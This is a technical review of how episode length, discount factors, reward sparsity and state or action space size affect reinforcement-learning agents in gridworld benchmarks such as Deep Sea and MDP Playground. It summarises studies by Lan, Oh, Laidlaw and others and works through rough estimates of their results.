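The chain's length is also its cap, so the two grow together. In the gridworlds of Lan and colleagues, the cap grows with almost no change in delay, so failure in both environments would be more informative than failure in either alone. If an agent copes with the long gridworlds but fails on the long chains, delay is a likely cause.

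Delayed reward can hurt learning in richer worlds such as Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and earns rewards for achievements along the way. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) describes a version that gives all rewards for technology achievements in one sum at the end of the episode. PPO could not learn this version. Two methods that spread the final reward back over earlier steps performed similarly at an episode length of 150, but at 1,000 the paper's proposed method did about twice as well as the other. Moving the rewards to the end makes them rarer as well as later, so delay may not explain all of PPO's failure.

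### Which discount factor works best?

The discount factor sets how far ahead the agent looks, so one might expect long episodes to call for a larger one. Lan and colleagues meta-trained Optim4RL under their default settings and then tested it with four discount factors in two gridworlds. The returns are averages over 10 runs, with 90% confidence intervals:

| γ | Discount horizon | small_dense_short | big_dense_long |
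|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 12.47 ± 0.14 | 18.13 ± 3.27 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 12.32 ± 0.09 | 25.01 ± 1.42 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 11.48 ± 0.09 | 25.45 ± 0.47 |
| 0.995 | 200 steps | 11.01 ± 0.17 | 22.07 ± 0.81 |

The shortest discount horizon gives the best result in the short world. In the long world, γ = 0.9 gives a much lower and less reliable return, while 0.95 and 0.99 are about equally good. The default of 0.995 isn't the best choice in either world.

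Collisions could explain the poor result at γ = 0.9. Suppose an agent expects to collect 0.1 reward per step for hundreds of steps. That future reward is worth 1 with γ = 0.9 and about 10 with γ = 0.99. A collision brings a penalty of 1 and a 50% chance of ending the episode, so the expected loss is 1.5 with γ = 0.9 and about 6 with γ = 0.99. Early in a 500-step episode, the expected undiscounted loss is about 26. The agent with γ = 0.9 therefore has less reason to take a detour around a bad object.

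The short world may favour a small γ because the observation shows where the objects are but not how many steps remain. If the learning algorithm treats the step cap as a real ending, the true value of a state falls as the cap approaches. With γ = 0.995 and steady reward, a grid with 50 steps left is worth about 4.5 times as much as the same grid with 10 steps left, but the critic has to give both the same estimate. With γ = 0.9 the ratio is only about 1.5, so the critic's error is smaller.

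The two worlds also differ in size and number of objects, so the table can't show that the cap causes the change in the best γ. Running the same four values of γ in small_dense_long would be a cleaner test. Some of the pattern may also be specific to Optim4RL, the only optimizer in the comparison.

Lan and colleagues also varied λ, the weighting in the advantage estimate. Agents did better in both worlds with λ at 0.9 or 0.95 than at 0.99 or 0.995, although a large λ relies less on the critic and so might be expected to suit long episodes. In big_dense_long the return was 23.57 at 0.95 and 20.55 at 0.995. Lower variance seems to have mattered more here than looking further ahead within the stretch.

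In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) used a 25 by 25 foraging grid with 40 rewards, split evenly between a cluster on the left and one on the right. They trained tabular agents at ten levels of cluster spread, using ten discount factors, each with about twice the discount horizon of the one before. At the five lowest levels of spread, the best discount factor was 0.938, a horizon of 16 steps. At the five highest, it was 0.969, or 32 steps. Reducing each cluster from 20 rewards to 2 also favoured larger discount factors, especially when the rewards were widely spread.

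The shift from 0.938 to 0.969 is a single step on the scale used, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though it appeared with several learning rates. The agent's table is indexed by its position and direction but not by which rewards remain. This may favour shorter horizons, because the value of a distant cell can reflect rewards that the agent has already collected.

Samiei and colleagues then compared three tasks with different caps:

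| Task | Episode cap | Best discount horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Collect 40 scattered rewards | 5,000 steps | 16 to 32 steps |
| Reach one goal and avoid lava | 2,500 steps | 32 to 512 steps |
| Reach a jackpot before it disappears, then collect small rewards | 6,250 steps | 128 steps |

The first task has twice the cap of the second but needs a shorter discount horizon, because another reward is nearly always close by. The cap alone is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead an agent has to look.

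Changing the discount factor γ can also change which behaviour is optimal. In one example, turning left gives 10 at once, while turning right gives 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72, so agents with γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 both go left. Comparing results across discount factors therefore requires a common score, usually the undiscounted return.

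An agent can learn several horizons instead of relying on one. Oh and colleagues found that their learned update rule does something similar without being designed to. After running it with γ = 0.995, they trained a small network to recover the true values of gridworld states from the agent's 30-number predictions. The recovered values were nearly as accurate as those of an ordinary critic at 0.995, and more accurate at smaller discount factors down to 0.9. Samiei and colleagues designed a method that keeps a separate table for each discount factor and learns how to weight them. It adapted when the task changed, but in five runs it favoured a poor discount factor on the jackpot task.

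### Are long horizons inherently harder?

In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal asked whether learning must take more episodes as episodes get longer, even when the total reward in an episode never exceeds 1. Without that cap, longer episodes would also mean larger values to estimate. For every method known at the time, the number of episodes needed grew at least in proportion to the episode length H, and Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that some such growth was unavoidable.

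Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, proved the conjecture false for tabular problems. Their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in a number of episodes that grows only with powers of log H. The argument runs as follows:

1. Lay a fine mesh over all possible worlds with the given states and actions, and list the best policy for each point of the mesh. One policy on this list is nearly optimal in the real world.
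2. Run a few policies and record what happened each time the agent took an action in a state. To evaluate another policy, replay these records. At each step, take the next unused outcome for the current state and the action the policy chooses. The result has the same distribution as a real episode.
3. If the records run out too often for some policy, run that policy for real. This can happen only when the policy visits some state-action pair at least about twice as often as the earlier policies did.
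4. No policy can visit a pair more than H times in an episode, so the number of visits can double only about log H times for each pair. The algorithm therefore rarely needs to run a new policy.

The list is enormous, but the number of episodes depends only on the logarithm of its length. The computing time grows with the length itself, which makes the algorithm impractical.

Later work removed the dependence on H entirely. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) did so at the price of a number of episodes exponential in the number of states. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) replaced the exponential with a polynomial. The latest bound comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*. They bound the regret, which is the total reward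 an agent loses over K episodes compared with an optimal one. With S states and A actions, and ignoring logarithmic factors, it is at most of order

$$\sqrt{SAK} + S^8A^3$$

For large K this matches the best possible bound for problems in which every episode lasts one step. The second term is still very large for any real gridworld. For the twelve-cell grid with four moves, 12⁸ × 4³ is about 27.5 billion. An agent can lose at most 1 per episode, so the bound is uninformative until the agent has run more than about 27.5 billion episodes.

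These theorems are stated in episodes, while benchmark budgets are usually set in steps. A budget of 30 million steps covers 600,000 full episodes at a cap of 50 but only 60,000 at a cap of 500. The theorems also assume non-negative rewards that add up to at most 1, while the suites include penalties and let returns rise with the cap. Finally, the theorems cover tabular problems. For large state spaces, where an agent has to generalise, Wang and colleagues noted that the known guarantees still got worse with H unless actions had deterministic outcomes.

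The theorems show that longer episodes need not be harder for an agent that can store every state and make the best use of its data. Deep reinforcement learning agents do neither, and the evidence suggests that longer episodes are harder for them.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) studied a combination lock with H states in a row. Each state has one correct action, which moves the agent forward, and one wrong action, which sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the end. It learned from a fixed dataset that covered the whole lock evenly, so exploration played no part.

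One experiment compared two versions of a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns the value of each action partly from its own estimates of later values. One version used a single actual reward before relying on an estimate, and the other used 64. As the horizon H rose from 256 to 4,096, the one-step version deteriorated faster. The two versions had similar training loss, which measures error against targets built from their own estimates, but the one-step version was much further from the true values. Its errors grew with distance from the end because small mistakes accumulated from one estimate to the next. Larger networks and smaller learning rates helped little.

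A longer lock also has more states to memorise, so the drop in performance isn't purely an effect of horizon. The comparison between the two versions is still fair in this respect, because both had to learn the same values.

A lock of 4,096 states with 64-step returns takes 64 bootstraps from end to start. A 500-step episode in the gridworlds of Lan and colleagues takes 25 bootstraps, and discounting reduces the influence of the distant ones. By this count, their long worlds have fairly short horizons, and accumulated bootstrapping error probably isn't the main difficulty. But their agents use a different algorithm and collect their own data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

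Park and colleagues found the same weakness on simulated robots. They trained four standard methods on up to one billion recorded steps for each of four tasks, including a humanoid in a large maze and a robot arm moving eight cubes. None solved all four tasks. Enlarging one method's network to 591 million parameters was not enough either, but using longer sequences of actual rewards improved results on many of the tasks. Simulated robot tasks can therefore also reveal trouble with long horizons, if they are long and reward only success.

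Several newer methods shorten the chain of estimates. With one-step bootstrapping, a goal T steps away needs on the order of T updates. *Transitive RL* (2025) estimates the value of a long route by joining the estimates for two shorter ones, and tests this on tasks of up to 4,000 steps. At best, joining routes needs only about log₂ T updates (*GTRL*, 2026), so 4,096 steps would take 12 rounds. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) splits each recorded route at its midpoint and learns the short pieces before the long ones. However, its estimates collapsed when both halves of the target came from the network being trained, without a slowly updated copy to stabilize them.

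Training on short tasks doesn't fully prepare an agent for long ones either. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports training a simulated four-legged robot to reach goals up to 10 metres away, then testing it on more distant goals. Some methods handled the extra distance better than others, but none generalised perfectly.

### The effective horizon

An episode can be long and still easy. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) defines the effective horizon, a number intended to measure how hard an environment is for an agent that explores at random. The definition is based on a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP).

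At each step of the episode, GORP tries every possible sequence of k actions. After each sequence it plays at random until the episode ends, and it repeats this m times and averages the returns. It then fixes the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. With A actions and episodes of T steps, this takes

$$T^2 A^k m = T^2 A^{\,k+\log_A m}$$

steps in total. For each k, let m_k be the smallest number of repetitions that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The *effective horizon* is the smallest value of k + log_A m_k over all k. In the worst case an agent may need on the order of A^T attempts, so the effective horizon replaces the real horizon T in the exponent.

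If only one sequence of T actions earns a reward, random play almost never finds it, and the effective horizon is about T. Deep Sea, a hard-exploration grid from the Behaviour Suite, is roughly like this. If every correct action earns a reward of 1, random play quickly shows which actions are good, and the effective horizon stays close to 1 however long the episode is. Delaying all of those rewards until the end of the episode doesn't change the effective horizon, because GORP always plays to the end before evaluating an action.

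By the same reasoning, the noiseless delayed chain has an effective horizon of 1 at any length, because trying each first action once reveals which one earns 1 (k = 1, m = 1). Yet an agent that learns from 20-step stretches finds a 50-step chain harder than a 10-step one. The effective horizon measures how much searching an environment requires, not how hard it is to pass a signal back through bootstrapped estimates. A suite needs delayed chains, or something like them, to test that difficulty.

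Laidlaw and colleagues built a dataset of 155 deterministic environments to test how well the measure predicts real results. It consists of 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen video games and 33 gridworlds from MiniGrid, with horizons between 10 and 200 steps. They listed every state of each environment to calculate the measure exactly, then trained PPO and DQN for 5 million steps. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

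| Prediction based on | Correlation with steps needed (PPO / DQN) | Accuracy on success or failure (PPO / DQN) |
|---|---|---|
| Real horizon and number of actions | 0.24 / 0.15 | 0.63 / 0.76 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.86 |

Always guessing "success" would be right for 61% of environments with PPO and 75% with DQN, and predictions based on the real horizon are barely more accurate. The effective horizon gives considerably more accurate predictions, and its correlations are about as high as the correlation between the two algorithms' results (0.77).

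Laidlaw and colleagues also found that in about two-thirds of the environments, an agent could behave optimally by always choosing the action that would be best if it acted randomly afterwards. PPO solved 80 of the 104 environments with this property and 15 of the 51 without it.

The measure predicted the effect of changing the rewards less well. The team made 77 versions of the MiniGrid worlds with extra rewards that guide the agent towards the goal. The correlation between the predicted and actual change in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. An older measure, which considers only rewards within a fixed window, reached 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN. This test is more relevant than the ranking of 155 very different environments to someone comparing altered gridworlds, and its result is much weaker.

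The first study covered only deterministic environments, but objects in the gridworlds of Oh and Lan reappear at random. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea. It gave each environment a 25% chance per step of repeating the previous action, and replaced GORP with a method that uses a neural network to estimate the returns of random play. This method succeeded in 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and in none of those where both failed.

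Calculating the effective horizon requires a complete table of the environment. That is feasible for Lan and colleagues' small gridworlds, which have at most 15,000 states, but not for their big dense ones, which have up to 23 billion states. The largest tables in the 2023 dataset have somewhat more than 100 million states. *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (2025) notes that measures of difficulty designed for agents that generalise are also intractable for the environments researchers care about. The effective horizon ignores generalisation, so it can't reflect what a neural network learns in one state and applies in another.

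By a rough estimate, the cap barely affects the effective horizon in the small worlds. An agent moving at random over 24 cells hits the bad object about once every 25 steps, and half of these collisions end the episode, so its episodes would last about 50 steps on average even with a cap of 500. A random agent would get much the same rewards under either cap, and the good object is never more than five moves away. By this measure, small_dense_long is about as easy to explore as small_dense_short. The longer cap mainly adds larger values, more bootstrapping and a larger loss of expected return from each collision.

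## What does sparser reward test?

When rewards are sparse, an agent has to explore to find one and also learn from updates in which most steps contain no useful signal. How hard each of these is in a "sparse" gridworld depends on what its designers made sparse.

### Sparse at first and sparse later

In the sparse worlds of Lan and colleagues, a collected object reappears after an average of 20 steps instead of 2. In the 13 by 13 tabular Sparse world of Oh and colleagues, the episode ends when the agent first touches an object.

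The table gives rough estimates of the number of steps per reward in these worlds. The untrained agent wanders evenly over the grid. The skilled agent heads for the nearest good object and never hits a bad one.

| World | Respawn probability | Steps per reward, untrained | Steps per reward, skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big sparse (Lan and colleagues) | 0.05 | 70 | 12 |
| Big dense (Lan and colleagues) | 0.5 | 60 | 4 |
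| Small dense (Lan and colleagues) | 0.5 | 26 | 4 |
| Tabular Sparse (Oh and colleagues) | 0 | 170 | 6 |

A tenfold difference in respawn probability hardly matters to an untrained agent. In a grid of 120 cells, it takes about 120 steps to find a given object by chance, so waiting another 20 steps for it to respawn adds little. The wait matters more once the agent can walk straight to its targets, and a skilled agent collects about three times as often in the dense world as in the sparse one. Lan and colleagues' density setting therefore mainly tests agents later in training. The grid's area and the number of objects determine how hard the first reward is to find.

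By contrast, the reward in the tabular Sparse world is the hardest of the four to find, but a new episode begins as soon as the agent collects it. A skilled agent that starts in a random cell gets a reward about every six steps, twice as often as in the sparse worlds of Lan and colleagues.

Designers can also spread the same rewards more widely over the grid. In foraging experiments by Samiei and colleagues, this changed which discount factor worked best.

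### How much of an update is informative

Suppose an ordinary actor-critic agent starts learning in the tabular Sparse world, and each update uses 20 steps from each of 64 parallel copies, or 1,280 steps in total. If the agent wanders evenly over the grid, it finds the good object seven or eight times during the first update and the bad one about as often. While the critic still predicts 0 everywhere, each find changes the advantages only of that step and the earlier steps in the same 20-step stretch, about ten steps on average. Around 150 of the 1,280 advantages are therefore nonzero, and the other steps contribute only the gradient of the entropy bonus.

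The parallel copies matter here because with only one, about four updates in five would contain neither a reward nor a penalty. Long runs of such updates can lead to an oversized Adam step when a reward arrives.

Zero gradients alone are not enough to conclude that reward is sparse. Lan and colleagues recorded the agent-gradients of an A2C agent over 30 million steps in big_dense_long, where reward is plentiful, and a large share of the gradients were zero by the end of training.

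### What dense reward tests instead

In a dense world even a random agent soon finds a reward, so the challenge is to collect efficiently, over and over. A rough estimate shows how well a trained agent could do in small_dense_short, a 4 by 6 grid with a cap of 50 steps. With diagonal moves, a random cell is about 2.3 steps away, and a collected object takes 2 steps on average to return. The number of objects an agent can collect is therefore about

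$$\frac{50}{2.3 + 2} \approx 12$$

Lan and colleagues report returns from 10.7 to 12.5 in this world, depending on the settings of the learning algorithm. An agent that used each wait to walk back to the middle of the grid, where the next object is 1.75 steps away on average, would get about 13 objects. The best agents already come close to this limit, so a better optimizer could raise returns only slightly.

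The first estimate gives 116 objects for the 500 steps of small_dense_long, but the reported return is only about 32. Lan and colleagues do not explain the gap, but episodes cut short by collisions could account for it. Half of the collisions end the episode. If the agent collected a good object every 3.75 steps, the best pace estimated above, and hit the bad object about once in 66 steps, the average episode would last about 130 steps and bring a return of about 32. At the same collision rate, the 50-step world would bring about 10.5, close to the 11.0 that Lan and colleagues report at their default discount factor.

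This calculation fits one unknown number to two results, so it only makes the explanation plausible. Recording the length of each episode would show whether the explanation is right. If it is, small_dense_long mostly measures how carefully an agent avoids the bad object, and collecting speed matters less.

Dense worlds also require little exploration. When Lan and colleagues varied the entropy bonus weight from 0.005 to 0.04, the return in small_dense_short stayed between 11.0 and 11.3. In big_dense_long, it was about 22.5 for the three lowest weights and fell to 20.0 for the highest. They don't report this comparison for the sparse worlds, where a larger bonus would have been more likely to help.

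The critic is harder to train in a dense world because its targets are large and noisy. Early in an episode of small_dense_long, a state can have a value of about 40. A collision with the bad object is equally likely to leave that value almost unchanged or reduce it to 0, so the critic has to fit a target that jumps between the two for the same state and action. In a sparse world, the drop is smaller because less reward was still to come.

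### Few good actions or late reward

Reward can be rare because few actions lead to it, or because it arrives only after a long sequence of actions. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) calls these spatial and temporal sparsity and solves a small mathematical model that contains both. The agent picks a sequence of M velocities in D-dimensional space, and most of its reward depends on how close it ends up to a target. This reward falls off with distance from the target as a bell curve, so an attempt that ends far away earns almost nothing.

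Let E be the squared distance between the agent's average end point and the target, measured in units of the target's effective width. When effort costs are negligible, E shrinks during learning according to

$$\frac{dE}{d\tau} = -c\,E\,e^{-E/2}$$

where τ is training time and c is a constant. The exponential factor nearly stops learning when the agent starts far away. Getting to within a tenth of a width of the target takes about 46 times as long from a distance of four widths as from two, and about 400,000 times as long from six. The effective width includes the agent's exploration noise as well as the size of the rewarded region, which is why exploring more widely can shorten the wait.

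The typical starting distance grows with the number of dimensions, D, so learning time grows exponentially with D. It does not grow exponentially with the number of time steps, M. Temporal sparsity only adds a later phase in which the agent, having learned to reach the target, smooths out its route.

The finding about spatial sparsity probably applies better to gridworlds than the finding about time steps. The model describes the average update, without the noise from learning on a limited number of episodes, and its agent does not bootstrap. Bootstrapping makes long delayed chains hard for A2C.

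Vastola and Rajan also found that learning slows down polynomially instead of exponentially when the target's position varies a lot from episode to episode. In their model, the policy's weights grow for a while, which works like extra exploration. Random object placement in gridworlds may also help in a simpler way, since in some episodes an object lies right beside the agent.

### Deep Sea and an optimizer that adds noise

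In Deep Sea, the hard-exploration grid from *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, the agent starts in the top-left corner of an N by N grid. At every step it drops one row and moves one column left or right, so an episode lasts N steps. The agent receives a reward of 1 in the bottom-right corner, which it can reach only by moving right at every step. According to *Uncertainty-sensitive Learning and Planning with Ensembles* (2019), each move right also carries a penalty of 0.01/N. A random draw for each cell, made once before training, determines which of the two actions moves the agent right.

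A random agent succeeds with probability (1/2)^N, which is 1 in 16 for N = 4, 1 in 1,024 for N = 10 and about 1 in 67 million for N = 26. Until the agent finds the reward, all its experience favours going left, which has no penalty and returns 0, although the best possible return is about 0.99.

According to *ISL* (2019), an agent that explores without a plan needs on the order of 2^N episodes, while an ideal explorer needs only about N. The grid has about N² state-action pairs, and each episode can try N of them. Getting close to N episodes takes *deep exploration*, which means acting now to learn something several steps later. In the Behaviour Suite experiments, which went up to N = 50, only Bootstrapped DQN coped well as N grew. It keeps several value estimates and follows one for a whole episode, so it can stick with an unusual series of actions long enough to see the result.

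Goldie, Lu and colleagues used Deep Sea to test a learned optimizer, OPEN, in *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* OPEN can add random noise to the changes it makes to the policy network:

$$u_{\text{new}} = u + \alpha_3\,\delta\,\varepsilon$$

Here u is the ordinary update for one parameter, ε is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and α₃ is a small constant. The optimizer's network sets δ, the amount of noise, separately for each parameter. The critic gets no noise because it does not need to explore.

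A first version of OPEN struggled in Deep Sea. Goldie and colleagues suspected that following the gradient makes the critic's estimates more accurate but misleads the policy by pushing it to move left, so they let the optimizer learn different updates for the two networks. They meta-trained it with and without noise, using 48 rounds of an evolution strategy on sizes between 4 and 26, and tested both versions on these and larger sizes.

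The version with noise achieved higher returns in large grids but did slightly worse in small ones, probably because the noise kept the agent exploring after it had found the reward. The optimizer also used more noise in larger grids, although it does not receive the grid size as an input, and reduced the noise as training went on. Each result covers 128 training runs of the agent, but each version of the optimizer was meta-trained only once, so luck in meta-training could account for part of the difference.

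Parameter noise has an advantage over an entropy bonus in a task like this. An entropy bonus makes each choice more random, so the agent must choose correctly by chance N times in a row. A parameter change persists and can make the agent favour moving right in many cells at once. This advantage should be smaller when the two actions' meanings vary from cell to cell, because no single change then favours moving right everywhere.

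Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, argue more generally that exploring by random choices or entropy bonuses ignores the structure of the environment and wastes data. Their method instead sends the agent to the goal with the highest ratio of estimated reachability to number of past visits, so that it heads for places that are both unfamiliar and within reach. To test the method, they built gridworlds with one-way cells, isolated rooms and traps. In one of them, most actions leave the agent where it is once it wanders into the wrong room, so it can fail by getting stuck as well as by missing the reward.

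Deep Sea is a clean test of exploration, but it doesn't isolate the rarity of reward. Increasing N simultaneously lengthens the episode, delays the reward, enlarges the grid and makes success exponentially less likely. A delayed chain of N steps would help separate these effects, because its reward comes just as late but is easy to find. If an algorithm solves the chain but fails in Deep Sea, the delay is probably not the cause.

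### Changing only the number of rewarded states

*MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) can vary reward density without moving the rewards further away. Its small, randomly generated environments have eight actions and eight states, two of which end the episode. An agent can get from any state to any other in one move. Density is the share of possible state sequences that earn a reward. For example, if a reward requires visiting three states in order, the six non-terminal states give 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible sequences, and a density of 0.25 rewards 30 of them.

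Rajan and colleagues trained DQN and A3C, the asynchronous predecessor of A2C, at several reward densities with ten random seeds each. The DQN agents learned even when few states gave reward. A3C did better as density rose, which they suggest might be due to poor exploration. But A3C with a recurrent memory did worse as density rose. They tentatively suggest that with many rewarding states, it is harder for the memory to settle on one, and they call for further study.

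The same reward density can therefore help one agent and hurt a closely related one, even in environments with only eight states. Researchers who compare optimizers using a single learning algorithm could easily mistake this interaction between density and algorithm for a property of the optimizer.

Rajan and colleagues also found a fault in existing software with this method. When they varied reward density for the agents supplied with the Behaviour Suite, the DQN agent's return rose in proportion to density, but the other agents' returns did not. The DQN agent took a fixed share of random actions throughout training, whereas the other agents reduced theirs over time. Rajan and colleagues concluded that the DQN agent explored too little early on and later could not fully use what it had learned.

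Their software can also make a sparse task denser by giving a fraction of the reward for completing part of a sequence. With this option, DQN learned more smoothly and its results varied less between runs. The improvement was smaller in evaluation, where only complete sequences earned reward. They attribute this to the agent observing only the current state, so it can't tell how much of a sequence it has completed. The extra reward compensates for a weak signal but doesn't give the agent this information.

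### When a denser task is harder

Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, built a counterexample to the idea that reward density measures difficulty. They treat an environment as a graph, with states as points and possible moves as arrows, and define reward density as the share of arrows that earn more than the usual reward. Their example is a 5 by 5 grid with an exit on one edge. Three of its 101 arrows lead into the exit, so its reward density is 2.97%.

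They then disabled up to four unrewarded arrows, one at a time. With four disabled, the density is 3/97, or 3.09%. An agent that moved at random for 200,000 steps, in episodes of 12 to 14 steps, reached the exit less often as density rose. Disabling each arrow closed off a way to the exit and also reduced the number of unrewarded moves.

The density changes by only about a tenth of a percentage point in Molinghen and Lenaerts's example, and they chose which moves to remove. The example shows that difficulty and density can rise together, but not how often they do in ordinary benchmarks.

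RiverSwim, an older test that *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) uses alongside Deep Sea, shows another way reward density can be misleading. RiverSwim is a row of six states in a river that flows left. Going left at the left end always gives a reward of 5. Going right at the right end gives 10,000, but swimming right succeeds only about 35% of the time. Two of the twelve state-action pairs give a reward, a far larger share than in the grid of Molinghen and Lenaerts, but exploration is still hard because an agent can settle for the small reward that is always within reach.

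In a more extreme case, adding 1 to every reward in Deep Sea gives every move a positive reward. The agent is no closer to finding the corner, because all episodes have the same length and every return rises by the same amount. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore proposes measuring *information sparsity* instead, meaning how little the agent's actions reveal about the return that follows. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adopts this measure and gives two reasons why actions may reveal little: transitions are highly random, or only a few states or sequences of actions reach the goal. The survey also distinguishes sparse reward from delayed reward, because actions can have frequent consequences that all arrive late.

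Molinghen and Lenaerts look instead at the structure of the task. They define a *bottleneck* as a smallest set of moves that, if removed, would cut every route from the start to the goal. If none of these moves earns a reward, the task has what they call zero-incentive dynamics, because the agent must get through the bottleneck without any sign of progress.

One study tested the effect of sparse reward in a cooperative gridworld where agents must block laser beams for one another before they can reach the exits. Two methods designed to discover intermediate goals, MASER and HAVEN, did no better than VDN, a simpler method that had failed to solve the task in earlier work. When the agents also got a reward for crossing each laser, every method learned to reach the exits.

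That change made rewards more frequent as well as better placed. A second experiment, on a smaller map, kept the density constant and gave the extra reward zero to four steps after the crossing. Across 30 runs per setting, agents learned better policies when the reward came sooner. Even these delays, much shorter than the 50-step chains of Oh and colleagues, made a visible difference.

The open grids of Oh and Lan have no bottlenecks of this kind, since every good object gives a reward as soon as the agent collects it. Delayed chains come close, but Lan and colleagues left them out of their suite, so none of their six worlds tests whether an optimizer can help an agent learn an essential step that earns no reward. A simple way to test this would be to add a locked door whose key gives no reward by itself.

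## What does a larger state or action space test?

A larger gridworld can be harder because objects lie further apart, so the agent needs more moves for each reward. It also has more states, so the agent visits each one less often. Beyond a certain number of states, a table with a separate entry for each one becomes impractical, and the agent needs a neural network, which can apply what it learned in one state to another.

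Enlarging a grid can increase the number of states much faster than the distance between cells. In the dense worlds of Lan and colleagues, going from a small grid to a big one roughly doubles the average distance between two cells, from about 2.3 moves to about 5, but raises the maximum number of states from 15,000 to 23 billion. A table with one 4-byte number for each state and action would need about half a megabyte for the small world and about 800 gigabytes for the big one. More memory wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent can only fill in entries for states it visits.

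### Objects that stay and objects that move

Oh and colleagues built two versions of their Dense world with the same 11 by 11 grid, four objects and episode cap. The tabular version has fixed objects and at most 1,936 states. The random version has moving objects and up to 121 × 122⁴ states, or about 27 billion. The average walk between objects is about the same in both, so comparing them separates the effect of the number of states from the effect of distance.

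The small world of Lan and colleagues shows why a table works poorly with moving objects. When the agent learns to step right toward the good object, the table stores this for only one position of the bad object. The bad object can be in any of 24 cells or absent, so the table has 25 rows for the same agent and good-object positions. The agent has to learn the move separately in each row, although the best move is the same in most of them.

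A neural network uses the same weights in all 25 states, which helps when the best move is the same across states and hurts when it differs, for example when the bad object is in the way. Moving the objects therefore tests whether learning carries over between states and whether the network can distinguish states that need different actions.

The two versions of Dense don't measure this cleanly, because Oh and colleagues also changed the agent. The tabular version uses a table trained with SGD, while the random version uses a network trained with Adam for ten times as many steps. It would be cleaner to train the network in the world with fixed objects too. Comparing it with the table there would measure the effect of changing the agent, and comparing the network's results in the two worlds would measure the effect of moving the objects.

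The choice of agent also changes the gradients that the optimizer receives. Oh and colleagues searched SGD learning rates from 20 to 80 for their tabular chains, while the networks in the random gridworlds used Adam with rates from 0.0005 to 0.005. The rates for tables are less extreme than they look because each update averages over 1,280 steps, so one visit to a state contributes only 1/1,280 of the average. With a rate of 40, a single visit changes an entry by about 0.03 times that visit's gradient. In a larger table, each row gets fewer visits per update, so its gradients shrink further.

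### When does a network beat a table?

*On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* compared DQN with Q-learning, the tabular method DQN is based on, and found that the better method depended on the number of states. Q-learning did much better in grids with fewer than 100 states. DQN with image input never found the best policy for FrozenLake, a grid with holes that the agent has to avoid. DQN did better in simplified versions of the Atari games Freeway and Breakout, which have millions of states, and Q-learning had not solved Breakout after 600,000 steps.

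Other results show that a network can also perform best in fairly small worlds. Conserva and Rauber (2022), in *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes*, introduced Colosseum, a software package for building small worlds and calculating how hard they are. They ran agents for up to 500,000 steps in 20 worlds with fixed-length episodes. They scored agents by regret, scaled so that 0 means optimal play throughout and 1 means the worst possible play.

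| Agent | Average over 20 worlds | Five empty grids | Two taxi worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (table) | 0.83 | 0.59 to 1.00 | 0.94 and 0.91 |
| PSRL (table) | 0.35 | 0.09 to 0.93 | 0.09 and 0.36 |
| DQN (network) | 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.10 | 0.66 and 0.87 |

PSRL (posterior sampling for reinforcement learning) keeps a probability distribution over possible worlds, draws one from it and acts as if that world were real. DQN received a short vector that identifies each state, such as the agent's coordinates. In an empty grid, cells with similar coordinates usually need similar moves, so what DQN learns in one cell helps in nearby cells. In the taxi worlds, the agent carries passengers to their destinations, so the best move also depends on where the passenger and the destination are. This may be why DQN lost its advantage there.

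The three agents also explore in different ways, and PSRL often ran out of its ten minutes of computing time, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the network. Colosseum can present each state as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the state's own position, which makes every pair of states equally similar. Training the same DQN agent once on coordinates and once on these lists would show how much of its success comes from similarity between states.

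### Nine actions or eighteen

More actions can make exploration slower and the task itself easier. The larger of Oh and colleagues' two action sets adds nine collecting actions to the nine movement actions. The added actions have little effect on what the agent can reach, but an untrained agent that chooses at random spends half its steps trying to collect something, usually where there is nothing to collect.

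| Random agent | 9 actions | 18 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps on which it moves | 89% | 44% |
| Steps to collect a given object on an 11 by 11 grid | about 120 | about 240 |
| Average episode length in Longer Horizon | about 16 steps | about 32 steps |

These rough figures ignore the grid's edges and assume that the agent spreads its time evenly across the cells. With 18 actions, the agent can collect a given object from nine cells, but only one action works in each. Its chance per step is therefore 9/121 × 1/18, or 1 in 242, half its chance with nine actions.

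The bottom row shows a benefit of the larger action set. Bad objects cut most episodes short in Longer Horizon, and an agent that must choose to collect an object picks up bad ones half as often. A trained agent gains more because it can ignore bad objects and collect good ones from the next cell, which saves a move each time.

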